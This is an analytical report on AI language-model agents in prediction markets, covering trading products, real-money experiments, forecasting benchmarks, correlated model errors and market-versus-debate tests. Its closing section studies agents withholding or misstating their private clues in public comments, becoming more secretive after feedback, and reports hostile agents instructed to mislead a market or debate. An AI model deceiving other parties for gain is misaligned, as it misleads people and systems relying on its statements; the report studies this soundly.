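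### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents could in principle trade on their own forecasts, but products sold as agents often do less. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency investment agents, found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. One product it describes suggests trades and waits for the user to approve them.

The investing app Public began offering AI agents for Kalshi's markets in September 2026. A customer describes a strategy, and a language model turns it into fixed rules, such as buying an investment when the odds of an interest-rate cut pass a certain level (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Once the customer approves the rules, they run as ordinary code that cannot trade outside the chosen conditions, so the language model does not decide each trade.

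Polystrat comes closer to an autonomous trader. The company Valory launched it on Polymarket in February 2026 as part of Olas, a system for running software agents on blockchains. Users keep control of their funds while the agent chooses bets around the clock. In an interview for the March 2026 CoinDesk article *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch, said that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, compared with less than half that share of human traders. The agents had made more than 4,200 trades in about a month. At the average rate in Bitquery's data, Polymarket handles that many in about 80 seconds.

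The comparison with humans is weak. The article says that only 7–13% of human traders make money, citing unnamed third-party data. But *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) found that 68.7% of 1.54 million Polymarket wallets were losing money in 2026 up to mid-October, which leaves as many as 31% in profit. In Pew's six-week sample, 44% were in profit. The agents' 37% after one month is unremarkable beside these figures. Jeff also presents the 37% as the agents' rate of return, but Minarsch was describing the share of agents that had made any money.

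Olas (2025) advertised accuracy of up to about 74% for selected earlier agents, but that figure is hard to interpret without the prices the agents paid. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether language models forecast well enough to beat the market.

People often say that AI agents account for 30% of prediction-market trading. An early version of this claim appears in *The Great Prediction War* (Noda, 2026), a January post on the blog of BlockEden, which sells infrastructure for blockchain applications. The post says that AI agents execute over 30% of trades and later that they contribute over 30% of volume. It gives no source for either figure and treats them as the same, although the two shares can differ because a trade can be worth a few cents or thousands of dollars. In March, the CoinDesk article made a different claim, that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents.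 It credits the analytics platform LayerHub but does not explain how LayerHub identified those wallets.

The claim about wallets is hard to believe, since even Della Vedova's generous rule labels only 5% of wallets as bots of any kind. An agent that traded rarely could escape that rule, but no published evidence shows hundreds of thousands of such agents. The claim about volume would be plausible if it referred to all automated trading, which accounts for 28% of the money by Bitquery's strict test. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* notes that a blockchain does not record what prompted a trade, so the claim has no sound basis if it refers only to language-model agents.

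## Does money at stake make an AI forecaster more truthful?

A language model owns no money, so if an agent loses $500 on Polymarket, its owner bears the loss and the model runs as before. The theorems about honest betting assume that a trader prefers more money to less, and a model may not have that preference.

Stakes can still influence a model in three ways. Its owner can instruct it to maximise profit. A developer can train it by rewarding forecasts that match the outcome or trades that make money. Or the owner can leave the model unchanged and shut down the agents that lose money, so that only profitable ones keep trading.

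### Telling a model that money is at stake

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by asking one model to forecast the same real events with and without money at stake. The closest is a pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), in which three models predicted whether six other models would answer each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The three models answered yes or no in every run. In half the runs, they also bet a fictional currency and were told to finish with as much of it as possible.

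The models were right 81.5% of the time when betting and 79.1% when not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The betting runs started worse than the others, at 75.3% in the first of four rounds, and finished better, at 87.2% in the last. But the betting models also saw their winnings and losses after each round, and this feedback may have helped them more than the stakes did. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right 168 times out of 170, while those of 1,000 or fewer were right 74% of the time. Bet size therefore indicated how likely an answer was to be right, but asking the models for probabilities might have been just as informative.

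*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 23 models attempted eight ordinary tasks, including sums, sudoku and copying out distorted text. Offering money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on performance. But both experiments measured accuracy, and a model that tries harder may become more accurate without becoming more honest.

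*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests honesty more directly, by checking whether models act on the probabilities they state. The researchers asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had about the diagnosis, its decision would reveal nothing more. The decisions did reveal more, but only slightly for the strongest models. The researchers did not pay the models for truthful answers, partly because it is hard to offer a model a credible reward.

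*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) compares the probabilities models state with the bets they accept. Each model answered 16 versions of a question about each of 500 cases in three settings, including the party game Werewolf. Some versions asked for a probability and others offered a bet at stated odds. A model looks inconsistent if it gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. Such mismatches were much rarer in the most capable models, whose answers to some versions predicted their answers to the others well. These models largely acted on their stated beliefs with no money at stake, so the consistency seems to come with capability. However, the study did not give them a reason to mislead anyone.

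Some models also give contradictory forecasts on related questions, which makes it unclear what their "true beliefs" are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Someone betting against the model's answers in this way could have locked in an average profit of 0.2% of the money staked, which trading fees could easily exceed. On six occasions, the guaranteed profit would have been at least 1%.

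### Six models with $10,000 each

The fullest test with real money had no comparison group. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model was instructed to maximise profit and to trade only when the expected profit was positive. Every 15 to 45 minutes, it received current prices, its holdings and a summary of its past mistakes, and could search the web before trading. It could put no more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

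| Model | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades |

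All six models lost money on Kalshi. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% of its account in a single session when several related bets failed. The models chose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets, and weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. The losses therefore show mainly that these models were poor at betting on temperatures and snowfall.

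Zhang and colleagues compare an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Polymarket average counts Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded, as zero. On Polymarket, models could search the whole site for markets, so they may have chosen better bets, or they may have risked less. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which the models had already lost an average of 13.8% by 14 February and 24.0% by the end.

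The experiment provides little evidence about truthfulness. It lacked a comparison group of models that traded without stakes, so nobody can tell what effect the stakes had. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the models' own probabilities with market prices, leaving that for later work, so their results do not show whether the models traded on their beliefs.

Four newer models had a shorter test, trading pretend money at live prices during the last three days of *Prediction Arena*. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1%, GLM-5 lost 4.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not trade. On Polymarket, Gemini gained 6.0% and Claude lost 10.1%. Three days is too short a period to rank the models, which are now well behind the frontier.

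*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026. The small model GPT-4.1 nano, told to maximise profit, lost 2.8%. A program trading at random lost only 0.1%, mostly because it traded so little. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.7%, nearly all of it from one bitcoin event.

Some AI traders have done far better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that a start-up founder's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The post attributes such winnings partly to speed and diligence, since a program can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals were arriving. Founders are also less likely to talk about agents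 that went broke, so the reported results are probably better than typical ones.

### How a good forecast loses money

In the earlier measles example, buyers bid 29 cents for the contract and sellers ask 31. If an agent correctly puts the chance at 32%, its forecast is better than the market's 30%, so it buys at 31 cents. Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer, in the schedule that Arora and Malpani use, is 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.5 cents here. The agent therefore pays 32.5 cents for a contract worth 32 cents on average, and loses an average of half a cent per contract.

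The AI could instead post a bid at 30 cents. The fee would fall to about 0.4 cents and the average profit would be 1.6 cents, if someone sold to it and the seller did not know something the AI had missed. This is one reason bots can earn more from speed and posting orders than from forecasting.

An agent can also lose by betting too much. If contracts cost 50 cents and pay off 60% of the time, ten bets will typically produce six wins and four losses. An agent that starts with $1,000 and stakes half its money each time will then have $712. An agent with the same forecasts that stakes 5% each time will have $1,092.

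In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied different betting rules to the same archive of forecasts from a live Polymarket agent. Betting $10 whenever the forecast favoured a contract lost 10.7%. Betting more when the forecast was further from the price lost 55.5%, because the largest gaps were often the agent's worst mistakes. Their own rule, which rejected doubtful trades and limited the size of the rest, gained 15.9%.

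That gain came from only 42 trades, too few to show that the rule would work again. The forecasts were also bad. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The result shows that a trading rule can change an agent's profit so much that profit is a poor measure of its forecasts. Wang and colleagues also cite Prophet Arena, a benchmark on which leading models matched the market's accuracy but still lost money.

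*Prediction Arena* also shows that a more accurate agent can earn a lower return. Grok 4.20 made money on 71% of its settled Polymarket positions but lost 1.9% overall, while GLM-4.7 made money on 11% of its positions and lost 0.1%.

### Training on outcomes

Training can change the forecasts themselves. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only information from before each event. The model wrote eight forecasts per question, a scoring rule graded each one, and training made the better-than-average forecasts more likely.

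Suppose an event did not happen and two of the forecasts were 20% and 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, so training pushes the model towards the reasoning that led to 20%. One event is a crude guide, since a forecast of 0% would have scored even better. Over thousands of events, though, a model that forecasts 0% too often will score badly on the ones that do happen.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with each of five proper scoring rules, all of which reward truthful reporting in theory, and got noticeably different forecasters. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Training with the logarithmic score did almost as well and reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 11 percentage points to 4. A rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50% left the gap at 9.5 points.

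Training made the model more accurate, but that doesn't establish that it became more honest. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) find in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, that language models hedge, often giving a forecast like 60% when the evidence supports 85%. They suspect that training on human approval caused this caution. If a model's internal estimate is already the higher number, a scoring rule may teach it to report that number. But training might equally change the estimate itself, and scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

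Whether money makes an AI forecaster more truthful depends on how its reward is calculated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that a model rewarded for its stated confidence does best by stating its true chance of being right only if the scoring rule is proper. Profit from a fixed-size bet is a weaker incentive to state an accurate probability. If a contract costs 50 cents and the agent always bets $10, it earns the same whether it says 55% or 95%, because only the side it picks affects the payment. In Hanson's LMSR market, profit depends on the exact probability the agent states.

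Rewarding an AI trader for correct predictions can reduce its profit. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2025) in which training a market-trading agent for accuracy improved its predictions but lowered its returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8%. Accuracy counts every correct prediction equally, while profit depends on how much money each prediction makes or loses.

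### Dropping the agents that lose

Owners can also apply financial pressure by choosing which agents to keep. No published experiment appears to have followed a group of language-model agents while their owners dropped the losers. Forecasting tournaments offer a rough substitute. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a contest with 173 bots and a $50,000 prize pool, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. In the summer contest, a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Choosing the best bots helps, although some of them may have reached the top by luck.

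Luck is a larger problem when owners judge agents on a few bets. If 1,000 agents each make ten even-money bets at random, about 11 will win nine or more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that reliably detecting that an agent's Brier score beats the market's by 0.02 takes about 350 settled forecasts. That is a large edge, since even a perfect forecaster would have it only if market prices were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points. Detecting an edge half that size would take about 1,400 forecasts.

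An owner who keeps the profitable agents selects for whatever made them profitable, which may be accuracy but may equally be fast trading or a willingness to mislead others.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI forecasters have improved quickly, whatever the effect of stakes. The best-known comparison with people is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

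Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit software that can look up many past values. The rest come from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in July 2024, so the institute had to compare scores from different sets of questions and adjust statistically for difficulty. It planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

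Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

Metaculus compares people and bots on the same current questions, which avoids the problem of the old human scores. Its professionals beat the top bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though professionals still took the top four individual places. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus tournament open to the public. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company,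 had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### Repeating the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, most forecasters see the market price before they answer. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, a figure published by the institute that runs ForecastBench. A model could achieve that correlation by slightly adjusting each price.

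A proper scoring rule rewards copying the market price because it measures only how close a forecast is to the truth. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). In the measles example, the price is 30% and the true chance is 32%. Copying the price scores 0.2180 on average, and a perfect forecast scores 0.2176. A model that does its own research and arrives at 42% scores 0.2276. Unless the model has information that the price doesn't reflect, copying is its best strategy.

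Copying the market price can also be honest. A forecaster who trusts the price more than her own estimate reports her true belief when she repeats it, though she adds no new information.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None demonstrably beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, because among 527 entrants a few would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone.

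The test was slightly harder than it sounds because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older and somewhat less accurate. Repeating the older price would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point scale, where answering 50% every time scores 50. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 69 scored higher than 70.9, though some may have been lucky.

ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, and would have done better by repeating the price unchanged.

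The institute had answers to much of this. Its scoring of market questions already subtracts the market's error, so an entrant can rank above the market only by outperforming it. It told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants can look up current information. It had also disclosed that its top performers saw the crowd's forecast, and it publishes a separate leaderboard, which it plans to retire, for models that don't. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so copying alone cannot explain why AI systems caught up with them. A high correlation doesn't prove copying either, since about half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasters would agree.

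Researchers disagree about how much information AI forecasts add to a market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading models added close to none, and that larger models did no better. Alur and colleagues had better results with a system that runs many searches, reconciles several forecasts and corrects for hedging. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecasts must have contained information that the price did not.

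Trading rewards copying the market price less than the Brier score does, because an agent that agrees with the price expects no gain from a bet and would still pay the fee.

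## Do markets made up of AI agents arrive at the truth?

Copying a market price works only while other traders keep adding information to it. If most of those traders are AI agents, they have to learn from one another's trades. By Ostrovsky's theorem, the price of a separable contract will end up right if traders can work out what each trade reveals. Galanis tested whether language models can do this.

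### Three traders and three clues

In Galanis's experiment, three agents bet on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three clues, such as whether sales in one country exceed 1 million, and each clue is equally likely to be yes or no. All the agents know how the clues determine the answer, but none sees every clue. Each agent starts with £1,000, and they take turns trading with an LMSR market maker. The prompt lists how far various trades would move the price, so the agents don't have to calculate this themselves.

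There are four levels of difficulty. The contracts are separable at all four, so the theorem covers them all.

At the easy level, there are three clues, and each agent sees one. The contract pays $1 if at least two clues are yes, and all three are. The first agent sees a yes, works out that the contract has a 75% chance of paying, and moves the price to 75 cents. It would have chosen 25 cents if it had seen a no, so the second agent can infer the first clue from the price. The second agent has also seen a yes, so it can raise the price to $1.

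At the medium and hard levels, the contract pays only if all three clues are yes. The medium level is easier because the last agent sees a no and knows at once that the contract is worthless. At the hard level, all three clues are yes, and the price should rise from 25 cents to 50 cents to $1. The last agent must infer the other two clues from the trading.

At the hardest level, each agent sees two of three clues, A, B and C. The contract pays only if exactly two of the clues are yes. All three are yes, so the contract is worthless, but no agent can tell this from its own clues.

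Agent 1 sees that B and C are yes. The contract then pays only if A is no, so agent 1 sets the price at 50 cents. If B and C had both been no, the contract could not have paid, and agent 1 would have pushed the price to zero. The other agents can therefore infer that at least one of B and C is yes.

Agent 2 sees that A and C are yes but can't see B, so it also thinks the chance is 50% and leaves the price unchanged. If C had been no, agent 2 would have known that B was yes. With all three clues, it would have moved the price to zero or $1. Agent 3 sees that A and B are yes, and it should infer from agent 2's inaction that C is yes too and push the price to zero.

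This is a disguised version of a well-known logic puzzle about people guessing the colour of their own hats. The models described that puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it while trading.

### How often the price was right

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Another 576 markets in April used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is "right" if its final price was within 10 cents of what the contract paid, and "badly wrong" if it was within 10 cents of the opposite value.

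| Level | Median price of the correct answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nearly $1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | Nearly $1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 73¢ | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 50¢ | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The typical January market solved the two easier levels and did no better than chance at the hardest. Some of the success at the hard level was probably luck. Among the least capable teams, the price of "yes" drifted towards about 75 cents at both the hard and very hard levels, although the answer was yes at one level and no at the other.

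The April models did better at the first three levels but no better at the fourth, where 66% of their markets ended near 50 cents. An outsider learns nothing from a price of 50 cents, but it is much less misleading than a confident wrong answer. People struggle with this kind of reasoning too, and most participants in similar experiments manage no more than two steps of thinking about what others know. The April models are now much weaker than the best current models, so newer ones may be able to solve the puzzle.

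More capable teams had lower average errors in the January markets, mainly because they avoided the worst mistakes. Capability made no detectable difference to the error in the median market. Agents earned more if they were more capable and less if their rivals were more capable. On average, agents lost £46, although the market maker's subsidy would have given them £25 each if they had all traded on correct reasoning. Of the eight January models, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit.

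Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets with the January models, giving the agents general findings from the first wave, such as that the third trader tends to earn the most. Accuracy did not improve. This is a weak test of whether agents can learn from experience, because the feedback did not include how to infer clues from a price.

Extending trading from three rounds to six or nine had no clear effect on accuracy. Letting the agents post public comments didn't either, even though honest comments would have revealed the answer. The starting price made no difference on average, but at the hardest level the worst markets did even worse when they started closer to the truth. In human markets, by contrast, an experiment Galanis cites found that random price shocks still had an effect after 60 days.

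Most real questions require less intricate reasoning. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) gave ten GPT-5.2 agents an easier problem. An event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, and each agent privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. The agents then traded through an order book. When the event was four days away, the final price missed the true probability by an average of 2.0 percentage points.

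The price was close to the truth mostly because every agent was well informed from the start, and the market added little. An agent that ignored the market and reported the share of successes in its own 200 draws would have missed by about 1.2 points on average. Pooling all ten samples would have cut the error to about 0.4 points.

### Ten copies of one model

Agents can also fail by making the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues set up LMSR markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and asked the copies to choose between a right and a wrong answer to trivia questions. The average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. A correlation of 0 would mean that one copy's mistakes give no clue to another's, and 1 would mean that all the copies miss the same questions.

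Averaging several forecasts helps because errors in different directions cancel out. If each of N forecasts has an error variance of v and the errors are independent, their average has a variance of v/N. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average is then as good as one from this many independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

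With ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, the effective number of agents is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because this number cannot exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies answered between 66.0% and 69.6% of questions correctly, while a single copy answered 70.2% correctly. These differences are within the margin of error, so the markets did not clearly reduce accuracy, but they didn't improve it either.

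The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agents were copies of the same model answering the same question with no private information. Hayek's case for markets depends on different people knowing different things. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tested this by dividing documents among forecasting agents. Their joint forecasts were about equally accurate whether they shared 30%, 50% or 70% of the evidence, and much worse when every agent read everything.

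### Does preference training make agents think alike?

Begin and colleagues blame much of the similarity on preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. They studied a method called direct preference optimisation and argue that it concentrates a model's answers on whatever the judges liked best, so copies of the model give the same answer more often.

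Their best evidence comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models for which the Allen Institute for AI published versions from before and after preference training. This training raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Another pair of models showed a larger jump, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version without preference training got only 54.3% of questions right. A model that is close to guessing makes nearly random errors, which keeps the correlation low.

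A higher correlation does not necessarily make a market worse. A model that gives the same answer every time has perfectly correlated errors, but each copy is as accurate as before. Preference training also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation by making Llama's answers more random. At the most random setting, the effective number of forecasters rose to 3.4, but accuracy fell from about 70% at normal settings to 61.9%.

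Mixing models varies agents' answers more than giving copies of one model different roles. Begin and colleagues compared Llama with three other small models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models answered separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much more accurate a mixed market would be. Giving copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, with no clear change in accuracy.

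The exact figures may not apply to real prediction markets. Most of the models were small, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where models trained on similar text are especially likely to share errors. Under a fixed rule, each agent bet only if its stated confidence was above the price, and it spent a larger share of its wealth when the gap was larger. Most of the agents gave confidence levels of 90–100% whether or not they were right, and none tried to infer anything strategic from the others' trades.

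Other studies also find shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Random variation between copies of a model was almost uncorrelated, so averaging could remove it. But different models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, so adding more models could remove only part of the error.

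*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which inflates the correlation. If an event with a 30% chance happens, every forecaster who correctly said 30% has an error of −70 points. Two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, so the 0.77 isn't comparable with the 0.70 for trivia questions.

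Diversity among forecasters is useful only if they are also accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared AI forecasters on 113 Metaculus questions and found that the best combinations used accurate models that made different errors.

### A market against a debate

Agents could also pool what they know by talking. Begin and colleagues compared their market with a debate in which ten copies of Llama gave answers and reasons, read one another's, and answered again. Some agents were instructed to identify the truth and then bet or argue against it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

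| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half the agents were honest, and the market did better when most were hostile. Only the difference in the last row is clearly larger than the margin of error. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than honest agents can correct them, while in an LMSR market it becomes more and more expensive to push the price away from a consensus. The agents also carried their winnings and losses from one question to the next, so a hostile agent that lost money early had less to spend later, whereas in a debate it could keep arguing without spending anything.

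The market's 59.6% accuracy with nine hostile agents is still suspiciously high. If those agents had been good at identifying the truth and betting against it, the price should usually have been wrong. Llama 3.1 8B often misidentified the truth and may not have followed its instructions reliably, so more capable hostile agents might do much more damage.

In a further test, hostile agents skipped a bet if the correct answer already cost more than 65 cents. Market accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine hostile agents, and from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight. The researchers' program made the agents skip these bets; the agents did not choose to, although Begin and colleagues say that the market leads its attackers to deter themselves. Because the program used the correct answer to decide when to skip, it stopped hostile trading when the price was right but never when it was wrong, which would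 have improved accuracy by itself.

### When AI traders price an asset better than people

AI traders look more impressive in experiments with an asset whose value anyone can calculate. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a set-up in which people often produce bubbles, bidding the price far above the asset's value before it crashes. The asset pays an average of 0.70 per period while cash earns 5% interest, so it is worth 0.70/0.05, or 14, and the experimenters buy it back at that price at the end.

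In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from the asset's value. In markets made up of 20 copies of one model, the typical gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Only Claude and GPT-4o qualify as "textbook-rational" under Henning and colleagues' classification, although they describe language models in general that way. Grok-2 produced a bubble and crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the asset well below its value.

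These agents' instructions contained everything needed to calculate the asset's value, so a trader could do well by calculating it and ignoring everyone else, whereas Galanis's agents could find the answer only by working out what others knew. A model can therefore trade more calmly than a human and still be poor at gathering information scattered among traders.

Even the calm depends on the model and on the other agents in the market. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in markets where six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The agents earned more for accurate forecasts, but their forecasts also set the price, which equalled the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecast 60, the price was 60. If everyone forecast 100, the price was about 98, so inflated forecasts were nearly accurate when all the agents shared them.

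In markets made up of copies of one model, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. Four other models, including o3-mini and o3, produced a bubble every time, with prices above 300 for at least three periods. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs, although only two of the six had produced them in single-model markets. Mixing models made these markets unpredictable, though it may reduce shared errors on trivia questions.

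The more capable models adapted to their rivals. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that tends to produce bubbles, Gemini began by forecasting 60, which was what the asset was worth, and then switched to predicting what the others would do. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings larger. Gemini's forecasts were more accurate than 60 would have been, but they helped keep the price far from the asset's worth.

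Prediction markets limit this problem, because an agent that holds its contracts until they settle earns money by being right about the event. But an agent that plans to sell earlier is in much the same position as Gemini, because its profit depends on what other traders will pay.

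## Do AI traders mislead others when it pays?

In half of the market set-ups in Galanis's experiment, agents could post a public comment with each trade. Every agent also wrote a private explanation that only it could read in later rounds. Nobody told the agents to deceive their rivals or to share what they knew. Comparing the public comments with the private explanations therefore gives some idea of whether language models volunteer the truth when silence or a lie might earn them more.

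### What the agents told one another

Galanis compared the January models' private and public messages in three ways, the simplest of which was length. Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40, and the private messages were longer on average in 99% of markets. He concluded from this that agents held back information in 99% of markets, but length is weak evidence of that. At the three easier levels, an agent can reveal everything it privately knows in four words: "My clue is yes." Private messages also include calculations and plans for later trades, so they would be longer even if the agent hid nothing. His second comparison, of the words the two messages had in common, has the same problem.

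The third comparison is more informative. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each public comment by whether it truthfully revealed the agent's clue, withheld it or stated the opposite. Galanis treats these as three steps on one scale of deception.

Only the last step on the deception scale is a lie. Keeping quiet is normal in a market, and the agents had no duty to help their rivals, but measured deception still rises whenever they go from revealing their clues to saying nothing. Galanis reports how agents moved along the scale, but not what share of their comments were lies.

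The judge's task is easier here than in most studies of deception, because each clue is either yes or no and the experimenter knows which. The judge could still make mistakes, though. If an agent sees a yes at the easy level and comments "I put the chance at 75%", others can calculate what its clue was, but the judge might count the comment as withholding. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the traders, so it graded its own comments as well as its rivals'. A judge that only checks comments against clues also can't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

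One agent's private message shows how easily a mistake could look like manipulation. The agent had correctly worked out that its contract had a 75% chance of paying. The price was 50 cents, and the agent planned to buy about 534 contracts. It said this would push the price to about 99.5 cents, "which is still below my true belief". Given its own 75% estimate, that purchase would lose about £65 on average, while stopping at 75 cents would make about £13. Other traders would have seen someone driving the price far above any honest estimate, but the message suggests that the agent was confused about the numbers rather than trying to deceive anyone.

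### Secrecy without much planning

Before the second wave of markets, Galanis told the agents what he had found in the first. The gap in length between their private messages and their shorter public ones then grew by about 15 words, and the odds that a comment withheld or misstated a clue became about 2.4 times as high.

The reason is unclear. The agents had learned that public comments had no effect on accuracy, so they may have seen little point in explaining themselves. They had also learned which kinds of trader earned the most, and may therefore have treated the others as rivals. Galanis used the same model versions in both waves, but he ran the second wave later rather than randomly assigning markets to the two conditions.

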